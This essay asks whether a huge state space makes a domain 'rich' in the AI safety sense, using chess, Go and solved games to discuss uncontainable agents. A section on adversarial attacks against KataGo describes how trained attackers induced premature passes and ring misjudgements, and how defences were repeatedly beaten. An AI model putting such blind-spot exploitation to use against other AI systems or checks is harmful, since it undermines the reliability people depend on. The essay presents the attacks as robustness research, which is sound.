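# Does a vast state space make a domain rich? The test of chess and Go

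## What a rich domain is, and how the size of a game is counted

In AI safety, a domain is rich if an agent smarter than us could do things there that we can neither work out nor rule out beforehand. Otherwise the domain is narrow, and we know the limits of what an agent could achieve there, however good it is. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to keep a capable AI system safe by restricting where it acts. An argument about what the system can and cannot do may still hold in a narrow domain as the system gets smarter, but in a rich domain the argument probably has gaps, and the system may find them before its designers do.

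Size is the obvious candidate for a quick test of richness. If a domain has an astronomical number of possible situations or actions, it seems that nobody could survey what might happen in it. Chess and Go (an East Asian board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones) are good test cases. Both have far more positions than any computer could visit, and in both the best programs now beat every human. But each move those programs play comes from a list of legal moves that anyone who knows the rules could write down. Even the 37th move with which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo startled Go professionals in 2016 was on such a list. So chess and Go look rich if we count positions, but rather closed if we look at the moves available in each one. To decide whether they are rich, we need a definition of richness and some idea of what the large numbers count.

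### The parts of a game

A domain consists of the states that can arise, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the rules that link them. Tic-tac-toe is a small example. Two players take turns putting a cross or a nought in an empty square of a three-by-three grid. Cross goes first, and whoever gets three in a line wins. A state is an arrangement of marks on the grid. An action is a legal move, which means putting a mark in any empty square, provided nobody has won yet. The action space in a given state is the set of legal moves there, so it has nine members at the start and eight after the first move.

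The state space is the set of all states that can arise, and counting them takes care even in a small game. The computer scientist Victor Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, used tic-tac-toe to illustrate the process. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Most of these can never occur. The players alternate, so there must be as many crosses as noughts or one more, which leaves 6,046. Some of those would require the players to continue after one of them had won, and excluding them leaves exactly 5,478 legal positions. If positions that are rotations or reflections of each other are treated as the same, 765 remain. Each of these figures is correct for a slightly different definition of what to count, and even on a board of nine squares the largest is more than 25 times the smallest.

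The game tree is the branching record of every possible course of play. It starts from the empty board, splits into nine branches for cross's first move, splits each of those into eight, and so on until every branch ends in a win or a full board. There are 255,168 possible games. If every game lasted nine moves there would be 9! = 362,880, but a game stops when somebody wins, and 1,440 games are over by the fifth move. There are many times more games than positions, because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order.

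A strategy is a complete rule for play. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) described it as a process for choosing a move in any position, and gave the deliberately bad example of numbering the legal moves by some standard procedure and playing the first. A strategy must include a move even for positions that its own earlier choices make unreachable, so even small games have a great many strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the number of strategies for cross is the product of the numbers of moves available in every position where it is cross's turn. That product has 1,245 digits. Nobody could list all of those strategies, yet most adults who have played a few games know that none of them beats an opponent who defends correctly.

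### Two definitions of richness

The standard definition of a rich domain comes from the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Richness comes in degrees, and a domain is rich "to the extent that" it meets two conditions. First, its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all of the best strategies. Second, we can't easily use its known mechanics (the known rules that determine what each action can lead to) to place absolute bounds on what can happen in it or on which goals an agent could reach.

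The word "irregular" in the first condition matters because a game can have a vast number of positions and still be solved by a simple rule. Shannon mentions the game of Nim, in which players take matches from several piles. A player can find out who is winning by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. The rule works for any number of piles of any size. Nim with a thousand piles of up to a million matches each has around 10^6000 positions, and a schoolchild with enough paper could play it perfectly. Nobody has found a formula like this for chess, and Shannon thought that probably nobody ever would, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

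The second condition concerns what we can prove impossible. Some bounds in chess follow directly from how the pieces move. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one. Other bounds take an argument, such as Shannon's proof that White can always get at least a draw in a variant of chess where a player may pass instead of moving. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just faced, so Black has no winning move either. This bound holds against an opponent of any strength, and the proof doesn't require examining any positions beyond the first. The argument fails in ordinary chess because passing is illegal. Each position in ordinary chess is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, but there is no practical method for telling which the starting position is.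 So whether chess meets the second condition depends somewhat on which outcome one asks about.

Yudkowsky defined richness relative to our own intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is presumably rich for a four-year-old. Conversely, as AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out, someone who could memorise the entire tree of chess games could be certain that no opponent would beat them. Memorising the whole tree is feasible for tic-tac-toe but far beyond us for chess, and that depends on our memories as much as on the games.

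In a rich domain, we lose the ability to contain the agent in thought. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possibilities in our minds. An agent is containable when we can survey its possible strategies and say precisely what it can and cannot do. In a domain narrow enough to search exhaustively, even an agent with superior intelligence is containable. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who has learned the basics can draw against a flawless opponent, which suggests that surveying an agent's strategies should not have to mean listing them all.

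Containing an agent is different from predicting its individual moves. A weaker player generally cannot predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But a weaker player may still know that certain things will not happen. Arbital also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts that we do not have. People in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because they did not know the physics. This cannot happen within the rules of chess, because the rulebook contains all the relevant facts, although people may be very slow to see what follows from them.

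Yudkowsky also sketched a scale of domains that runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, and then through the human brain and the Internet to the real world as a whole. A logical game is the game as a formal object, with nothing outside its rules. A real-world game is the same game between physical players with physical equipment, where somebody might bribe the opponent or switch the pieces (the note *real is rich* gives both examples for chess). The three logical games are in order of size, which fits the view that size counts for something. But real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, even though its board has only 5,478 legal positions, so the scale cannot be a ranking by the number of positions on the board.

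AISafety.info, a website where a team of specialists and volunteers explains the risks of advanced AI to newcomers, gives a second wording of the definition with a different logical form. Its article *What is Vinge's principle?* counts a domain as rich if *either* condition holds. The article uses chess as an example of the first condition, a space of actions and strategies too large or irregular for us to find the optimal ones. It uses geopolitics as an example of the second, where we cannot place absolute bounds on what is achievable. The article adds that any domain in which we keep discovering better strategies is necessarily rich.

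Whether size alone can make a domain rich depends on whether the two conditions are joined by "and" or "or". If both are necessary, size is not enough, because it bears directly only on the search. A domain could be far too big to search and still be narrow, if its rules gave us good enough bounds. If one condition is enough, any space too large for us to search is rich, including that of chess. AISafety.info gives no reason for the "or", which may be just a loose paraphrase. It does suit the article's aim of explaining why we cannot predict a smarter agent's moves, since for that it is enough that we cannot find the best moves ourselves. For containing an agent, "and" seems better. Someone worried about what a chess program might do wants to know whether anything could happen beyond a lost game, and not knowing the best reply to an opening has little bearing on that.

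Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives another definition, on which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions than the current best. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where there is nothing left to improve. It also excludes some enormous problems where the only good solution is out of reach and no other attempt is better than the rest. An example is a forty-digit code that one can only guess. There are 10^40 possibilities, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so a much more intelligent agent would guess about as badly as we would.

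### How many positions chess and Go have

Allis calls the number of legal positions reachable from the start of a game its *state-space complexity*. For chess, this number depends first on what is counted. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, distinguishes a diagram, which records only the contents of the 64 squares, from a position, which also records whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available and whether a pawn can capture *en passant*. Either is legal if some valid game leads to it. Even a position omits part of the game's state. Shannon also included the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a game can end in a draw after fifty moves without either.

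Shannon's estimate was 64!/(32!(8!)^2(2!)^6), or roughly 10^43, which is the number of ways to place all 32 chessmen on the board, treating identical men as interchangeable. Gourion notes that the formula omits every position in which a capture or pawn promotion has taken place and includes a great many that could never arise, mostly because of where the pawns are.

The best current figure for the number of legal chess positions comes from random sampling. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp (2025) constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that is guaranteed to contain every legal position. He numbered the candidates so that a random number could be turned into a random position, and drew two million of them. He and several helpers then determined whether each was legal by producing either a game that leads to it or a proof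 that no game does. Between 5 and 6 per cent were legal, which gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10^44, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.03 × 10^44 either way. An earlier sample of a million positions had given 4.79 × 10^44.

I would trust this figure to well within a factor of two.

Allis had tried the same technique on tic-tac-toe, where the exact count is 5,478. Ten runs of a thousand samples each gave estimates between 4,920 and 5,983, with an average of 5,479. Chess has no exact count to compare with, but the upper bound of 8.7 × 10^45 does not depend on sampling.

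In *Sequencing Chess*, the physicists Atashpendar, Schilling and Voigtmann (2016) used a rougher method. They measured how many moves it takes to get from one random position to another and inferred that about 10^47 positions are accessible, which is above the upper bound. More usefully, they found that the space seems to consist of separate pockets with few routes between them, and that the pockets in which real games take place make up something like 10^-20 of the whole. Gourion found that there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal diagrams without promotion, so almost all of the 10^44 legal positions can arise only after some pawn has promoted. Most of the positions included in the number people quote for chess would not arise in any sensible game.

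For Go the count is exact. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones has at least one empty point next to it. The legal arrangements on a two-by-two board can be counted by hand. Of the 81 arrangements, 16 have no empty point and 8 have a stone hemmed in by two of the opponent's, which leaves 57. For the full board, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, used a program that fills the board one point at a time and stores only the border between the filled part and the rest. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed legally in exactly the same ways, so the program needs only a running total for each kind of border. There are up to 363 billion kinds, and the computation took more than 250,000 processor-hours. It found about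 2.08 × 10^170 legal arrangements, or 1.2 per cent of 3^361.

An earlier estimate from simulation was 2.089 × 10^170, which is some further reason to trust sampling for chess. The Go figure counts only board positions. Under the common rule that forbids a player to recreate any earlier position, the legal moves also depend on the history of the game, so the number of full states is even larger.

### How many moves and games

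The other common measure of size counts the possible courses of play. If a position has *b* legal moves on average (the game's branching factor) and a typical game lasts *d* moves, counting each player's moves separately, then the tree of possible games has roughly *b^d* endpoints. Allis uses this number to approximate what he calls *game-tree complexity*, the number of endpoints in a tree that includes every move at every level and is just deep enough to settle who wins from the starting position.

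For chess, 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game give 35^80, or about 10^123. Shannon had reached 10^120 by assuming about 30 legal moves for each side, which gives about a thousand possibilities for a move and its reply, and 40 such pairs per game. He remarked that a machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the figure is actually closer to 10^106. For Go, 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game give about 10^360.

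These figures are much less certain than the counts of positions. If the average game of Go lasts 211 moves, a figure for professional games, the same formula gives about 10^506, so a modest change in one input adds 146 orders of magnitude. Nor is *b^d* a count of the games the rules permit, since most of those are extremely long. The two-by-two Go board has 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games. For the full board, Tromp and Farnebäck prove an upper bound on the number of games of 361 raised to the power of the number of legal positions.

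The right measure also depends on how it will be used. The state space is the relevant measure for solving a game by going through every position, and in 1994 Allis put the practical limit at about 10^11 positions. A search of the game tree can skip any branch that cannot affect the result. With the moves in the best possible order, this reduces the number of endpoints to about the square root of the total, which for chess would be some 10^62, still far too many to search.

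Some games have far larger action spaces than Go. The table gives common estimates, with *b^d* worked out from the two columns before it.

| Game | Legal positions | Moves per turn (*b*) | Turns per game (*d*) | *b^d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 4 | 9 | 262,144 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 35 | 80 | about 10^123 |
| Go | 2.08 × 10^170 | 250 | 150 | about 10^360 |
| Arimaa | about 10^43 | 17,281 | 92 | about 10^390 |
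| Connect6 | at most about 10^172 | 46,000 | 30 | about 10^140 |

Arimaa is played on a chessboard, and each turn consists of up to four steps. In Connect6, a player places two stones per turn and tries to get six in a row. Both games have a huge number of possible moves because each turn combines a few simple choices. In Connect6, for example, an almost empty board of 361 points offers more than 64,000 pairs of points. Games also rank differently on different measures. Arimaa has about as many positions as chess but roughly 500 times as many moves per turn. Connect6 has the most moves per turn in the table, but its game tree is much smaller than Go's because its games are short.

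### Three claims about size

According to the size criterion, a domain is rich because its state space or action space is vast. This could mean that size is sufficient for richness, in which case one vast but narrow domain would refute it. Nim already refutes the crudest version, so a defender should probably restrict the claim to irregular domains for which we have no formula. Chess and Go are the natural test of that restricted claim. The defender has to show only that the space is too large for us to search on the "or" definition, but on the "and" definition must also show that size stops us from finding bounds, and it is less obvious why size would do that.

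The claim could instead be that size is necessary, meaning that no small domain is rich. A small domain that we could neither search nor bound would be a counterexample. Real-world tic-tac-toe looks like one only if we count just the positions on the board and ignore the players, the table and everything else that can affect the result. A test of this claim therefore has to measure the domain in which the agent actually acts.

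The weakest claim is that size contributes to richness, in that more states and actions make a domain harder to search or bound, other things being equal. A single counterexample of either kind would not refute this claim. The best evidence would come from games that have the same rules but differ in size. Go provides such a series, with 57 legal positions on the two-by-two board, about 414 billion on the five-by-five and about 10^38 on the nine-by-nine.

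## The argument that vast size makes a domain rich

The best argument for the size criterion has three premises. It is meant for irregular games like chess and Go, which have no known formula like the one for Nim.

1. If a space is too large for us to search, we cannot find its best strategies.
2. If we cannot find the best strategies, we cannot foresee what a stronger player will do.
3. If we cannot foresee what a stronger player will do in a domain, the domain is rich.

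Chess and Go are far too large for us to search, so both are rich if the premises hold. Size appears only in premise 1. The rest of the argument is about what follows from our ignorance of good play, whatever its cause.

### Why a large space hides its best strategies

In principle, backward induction could solve both games, as the economist Igami (2017) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*. This method starts from finished positions, whose results the rules determine. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a won ending, and the same reasoning carries back to the starting position. The method requires no insight into the game, but it needs a result for every position. At one byte per position, a table for chess would take about 5 × 10^44 bytes. All the hard disks produced in 2016 could hold about 7 × 10^20 bytes, so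 storing the table would take some 7 × 10^23 years of production at that rate.

Numbers like these come from combinatorial explosion, in which every additional choice multiplies the number of cases. With 35 legal moves per position, searching one move further ahead in chess takes 35 times as much work. A computer a thousand times faster that examined every continuation would therefore search just under two moves further in chess and just over one in Go. Extra pieces have a similar effect. A database of all chess endings with five pieces on the board takes 7.05 gigabytes, and one for six pieces takes 1.2 terabytes, about 170 times as much.

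Programs therefore have to approximate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked a limited number of moves ahead and used a formula to score the positions it reached. IBM's team had adjusted its 8,150 parameters by hand. As Igami points out, a perfect formula would have made looking ahead unnecessary.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, seems to offer firmer support than the limits of present hardware. It describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it needs versions of chess and Go that can be played on any n × n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under Japanese rules, in 1983. A problem is in the class EXPTIME if some algorithm solves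 it in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial such as n^2. It is EXPTIME-complete if every other problem in the class can also be efficiently translated into it. Some problems in the class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete ones have none either, whether or not P equals NP.

These theorems rule out a quick method, like the one for Nim, that would identify the winner on boards of every size. They imply nothing strictly about the ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard or 19 × 19 Go board. A single board has finitely many positions, so a complete table of answers exists, and the time needed to look one up has a fixed limit. Ordinary chess could even have a short formula without contradicting the theorems. The theorems also concern the hardest positions on each board, and the starting position may be much easier. Generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete too, yet researchers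 have solved the standard 8 × 8 game.

The evidence that size matters in games on fixed boards is mostly empirical. The computer scientist Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that games with more reachable positions are generally harder for both humans and computers, and "require more intelligence". Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board, fits this pattern well. It has about 10^71 positions, and Igami attributes the long weakness of shogi programs to its more complicated state space. Bonanza, the program that changed this, evaluated positions with a formula of 50 million parameters, so its developer had to fit them statistically to records of professional games.

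But size is only part of what makes a game hard. On Plaat's figures, Othello has about 10^28 positions, many fewer than chess, yet rules of thumb about material and mobility work less well there. The methods that had worked for chess and checkers worked less well in Go, partly because nobody had found a quick way to estimate territory and because the effect of a stone may appear only much later. A program beat one of the best Go players in 2016, a year before one first beat the holder of shogi's Meijin title, although Go has about 10^99 times as many positions as shogi. Match dates are rough evidence, since they also depend on who agreed to play and how much money and effort went into each program. Still, Plaat seems right to make the claim only "in general".

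A defender of the size criterion can reply to the point about solvability in principle with an argument from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon wrote that a well-structured problem should have, among other things, a definite test for a solution and a way to represent the possible states and legal moves, and that all this should take only a practicable amount of computation. Chess easily satisfies the formal conditions. But a move is correct only if it preserves the best achievable result against every reply, and no player can test for that. Players have to use substitutes, such as winning material or making the king safe, and revise them as the opponent's moves bring new considerations to mind. Simon concluded that chess may be well structured while a player considers a single move, but is ill structured over the course of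 a game.

This is probably the best defence of premise 1, because it makes the difficulty depend on the player's resources, as Yudkowsky's definition of richness does. The rules of chess are still definite, however. The player's task of choosing good moves is ill structured, but that is a different task from working out what could happen on the board.

Premise 1 is weakest where it assumes that finding the best strategy means searching the whole space, because most of the space is often irrelevant. Go players who study life-and-death problems, which ask whether a group of stones can avoid capture, can see that moves in distant parts of the board make no difference. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 such problems on the full 19 × 19 board that programs have solved by searching only the relevant area. Each proof covers every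 continuation that matters, although the board has 10^170 legal arrangements. The number of positions can therefore greatly overstate the work of finding a best strategy. But nobody has found a large enough reduction for the full games of chess and Go, so premise 1 is true of them at present.

### Why a stronger player's moves are hard to foresee

The main support for premise 2 is Vingean unpredictability, named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found it hard to write about characters more intelligent than any human. Deep Blue is the usual example, since anyone who could predict its every move could play chess as well as it did. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the general version as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart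 as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. Even fairly weak players can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as an obvious recapture or the only legal way out of check. Someone who guessed 95 per cent of its moves correctly might still lose every game by playing the other 5 per cent badly. The proof also has to assume that the person predicts unaided. IBM's engineers could have predicted Deep Blue perfectly by running a second copy with the same settings and the same time per move, but then they and the copy together would have played as well as Deep Blue.

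Size also appears nowhere in the argument. A four-year-old cannot predict an adult's every move at tic-tac-toe, for the same reason that we cannot predict Deep Blue's. Size matters because it allows for players stronger than us. We can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then no stronger player is possible, but we have not found the best strategies in chess, so programs can be stronger than us, and many now are. Premise 2 connects our ignorance to unpredictability in this way, and the connection seems sound for chess and Go. Experience also supports it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how programs trained by trial and error keep finding strategies that people did not expect, some of which have changed how experts play.

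Arbital's article on cognitive uncontainability notes, however, that an agent could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable if it searched a part of the space that humans have difficulty with. Most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things may fit this description. In the best-documented case in Go, the roles are reversed, and a superhuman program fails to anticipate its opponent's moves.

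### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own turns, and used KataGo's neural network to estimate KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It could query the network about any position but could not see its weights. It began with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

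The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

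The attacker loses to human amateurs. But it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games with it against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

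KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. This protected KataGo against the original attacker, but the attacker began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They found a successful attack on every defended program.

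| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, same defence | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring, after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
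| KataGo in May 2024, same defence | Ring, after further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring, after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that interleaving transformer layers with layers of the usual kind cut the attack's measured probability of success from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent on 24 games from the original attack. But this test used a fixed attack, which Tseng and colleagues had found fairly easy to defend against. They had found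 it harder to resist an attacker that trains against the new defence. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of superhuman Go programs.

The attacks are relevant to the size criterion because they are good evidence that a superhuman player can leave parts of a large space unexplored. KataGo had not learned to judge rings correctly from millions of training games, and its users had apparently not noticed the weakness in the years since its release. If a player far better than us has missed parts of the game, we can hardly claim to have explored all of it ourselves.

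It is less clear that size causes the gaps. People easily learn to defend against the ring attack, although they have seen far fewer positions than KataGo. Since the program with a vision transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only an opponent that reasons exactly as it does. A comparison with small games would help. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies the difference between superhuman play (beating strong opponents) and perfect play (choosing an optimal move in every legal position) in Connect Four and in Chomp, where players take bites from a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Both games are small enough for an exact solver to check the program's moves, so if a program usually wins but still misses optimal moves, the cause cannot be that the space is too large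 to search.

### Whether unforeseeable moves make a domain rich

Premise 3 is false as it stands. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with correct play, so a perfect player could choose one at random. Nobody could predict the choice, but tic-tac-toe would still be a narrow domain. A defender of the argument needs to exclude surprise that comes from random choice and keep surprise that comes from skill.

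*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer studies the system's output up to time *t* and uses it to predict the item that will appear at a later time *T*, with expected error E[ℓ(t, T)]. The output is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some still later *T′* with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so an observer who stops learning will eventually face something harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the history always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

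A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and the noise never becomes harder to predict after that. The random tic-tac-toe player fails for the same reason. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo passes if we treat the successive strategies from its training as its output. It learned to beat the best human players with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People could improve their results by studying its play, but further training produced strategies that beat even those who had studied the earlier ones.

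So a defender can revise premise 3 to say that a domain is rich if a stronger player can keep surprising us in ways we can learn from. This is close to AISafety.info's remark that any domain in which we keep discovering better strategies is rich, and it makes Go rich for human observers. On this view, richness can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft, which is open-ended for an aerospace engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows them all. The surprises may also run out, since a finite game presumably cannot supply new and better strategies forever. Their definition allows for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon.

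Even the revised premise works only if richness depends on strategy alone. Under the definition that joins the two conditions with "or", a domain is rich if we cannot find the best strategies, and premise 1 already establishes that without relying on prediction. Under Yudkowsky's definition, we must also be unable to place firm bounds on what can happen, and surprising moves are weak evidence of that. Yampolskiy himself notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which moves their programs would make but did expect them to try to win. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics would still let us rule out some possibilities in a world with dominant AI. We know all the rules of a board game, so we can use them to rule out possibilities in the same way.

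The argument therefore shows that moves are unpredictable. While we remain weaker than the best programs at chess and Go, we cannot predict exactly what they will play, and the size of these games makes it unlikely that we will catch up. Even a large surprise of this kind, such as the ring attack, need not involve any surprise about what is possible. KataGo's estimates were wrong for most of the game, but its opponent could only place stones or pass, and the worst possible result was losing the game.

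## Large games that were solved and small games that resisted

A premise of the argument from size is that the best strategies are harder to find in a larger space. Solved games are a good test of this, because somebody has found a best strategy for each one and we can see how much work it took.

### Three degrees of solving

Allis distinguishes three senses of solving a game. Solving a game *ultra-weakly* means establishing its result under perfect play, even without knowing how to achieve it. Solving it *weakly* means finding a strategy for each player that secures at least that result from the starting position. Solving it *strongly* means finding such a strategy for every legal position.

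For a game to count as weakly or strongly solved, the strategy must also run on reasonable resources, which Allis takes to mean a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because searching the entire game tree is a correct strategy, even though nobody can carry it out.

A weak solution can leave a lot unknown. Someone who has weakly solved tic-tac-toe never loses, but may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. If the first player can force a win, a weak solution may give the second player poor moves, since the second player loses to perfect play whatever it does. But a weak solution is often enough for containing an agent, because if we have a winning strategy for one side, no opponent can beat it from the start of the game, however intelligent. Yudkowsky's first condition requires more, because it concerns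 whether we can find *all* of the best strategies.

### How Allis solved go-moku

In go-moku, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 15 × 15 points, with Black starting. The first to get five in a row wins, and in the free-style version six or more also wins. Allis puts the number of positions at up to about 10^105, some 10^60 times as many as in chess. (There are 3^225, or about 2 × 10^107, ways to fill the board, but most of them break the rules.) Allis solved the game in August 1992, showing that Black can force a win, and published the solution in 1994.

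Japanese professionals had already said that Black, who moves first, can force a win in go-moku, but their evidence had large gaps. After a first move in the centre, White has 35 essentially different replies, and a 32-page analysis from 1981 covered only two of them. Even the program that was world champion in 1991 once reached a provably lost position as Black.

Allis began by watching two Russian experts at computer tournaments. They won by chaining threats. A *four*, which is four stones and one empty point in a line of five, threatens to win on the next move, so White has to fill the empty point. A *three* threatens to become a row of four with both ends open, which White could no longer stop. White can block a three at only two or three points. Black keeps making threats until one stone creates two at once. The experts quickly found chains of 5 to 20 moves, counting both players' moves,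 mostly by ignoring which reply White would choose.

Allis turned this habit into a search. After each of Black's threats, the program gives White all of the direct replies at once, so White may get three stones in answer to one. An extra stone never hurts its owner in free-style go-moku, so if Black's series of threats still wins, it also wins against any single reply. White has no choices to make, so the search becomes a one-player puzzle of finding a series of threats that ends in five in a row or an open four.

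White might still break the chain with fours elsewhere on the board, so the program looks for any series of White threats that either wins or occupies a point the chain needs. If it finds one, it rejects the chain, even though Black might have had an answer. As a result, the program misses some wins but never accepts a false one.

Black can't force a win from an empty board with threats alone, so Black also needs quieter moves. Allis found these using proof-number search, which builds a tree of positions and always expands it where the fewest further results seem necessary to settle whether Black can win. A proof that Black wins needs only one winning move in each position where it is Black's turn, but it needs an answer to every legal move White could make.

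That difference allowed Allis to restrict Black to ten candidate moves per position, although more than 200 are usually legal. The program scored each move with a crude formula that gave up to four points for each new three and one or two for a promising pair of stones, and it kept the top ten. If Black can win using only those moves, Black can also win the full game. The restriction might have made the search miss a win, but it could not have produced a false one. Restricting White in the same way would have invalidated the proof, because an omitted move might have been the refutation.

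The program therefore had to rule out White's moves by reasoning. It first tested what would happen if White passed. If Black then had a winning chain, White had to play somewhere that interfered with it, because every other move lost to that same chain. In one position from the thesis, this left 35 points for White to consider. The program then found new chains that beat some of those moves, which left 19.

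The free-style solution took 11.9 days of processor time on eleven workstations in Amsterdam, which were available only outside office hours. The searches created 5.3 million nodes, and the solution has 138,790 records, with a longest line of 35 moves. Allis also chose several hundred of Black's moves by hand, taking some from the Japanese analysis. This is legitimate, as is the limit of ten, because a winning move wins regardless of how it was found.

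A separate program then checked that the database contained a reply to every White move. It found gaps left by computer crashes and an error in the code that selected White's relevant replies. After repairs, the final check succeeded. The checker used the same chain-finding code as the solver, so the proof still depends on that code being correct, as Allis acknowledges.

Changing the rules can make a game much harder to solve even if the board stays the same. In professional renju, a relative of go-moku with about as many positions, restrictions on the opening give the players almost equal chances. Allis expected nobody to solve the game in the foreseeable future, because the go-moku proof had relied on Black's large advantage.

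### Small games with enormous solutions

Nine men's morris has only about 10^10 positions. Each player places nine men on a board of 24 points, then slides them along its lines and removes an enemy man for every row of three. Ralph Gasser showed in October 1993 that it is a draw. He had no long forcing chains to exploit, so he worked backwards from the end of the game to build databases of the later positions, then searched forwards through the 18 opening moves. The solution covers about 7.8 × 10^9 positions, roughly 56,000 times the number of records in the go-moku solution.

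Awari, an African game in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits, took even more work to solve. Allis predicted in 1994 that it would be the next game solved, because it had only about 10^12 positions. It was not solved until 2002, when John Romein and Henri Bal used 144 processors to compute the result of all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions and found that awari is also a draw.

In *Solving games*, Heule and Rothkrantz collected the number of positions that each published solution has to store. The table shows six of these games. Qubic is four-in-a-row in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. In domineering, one player places dominoes vertically and the other places them horizontally.

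| Game | Published | Positions, at most about | Positions stored in the solution | Essential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10^30 | 2,929 | Threat sequences |
| Go-moku | 1994 | 10^105 | 138,790 | Threat sequences |
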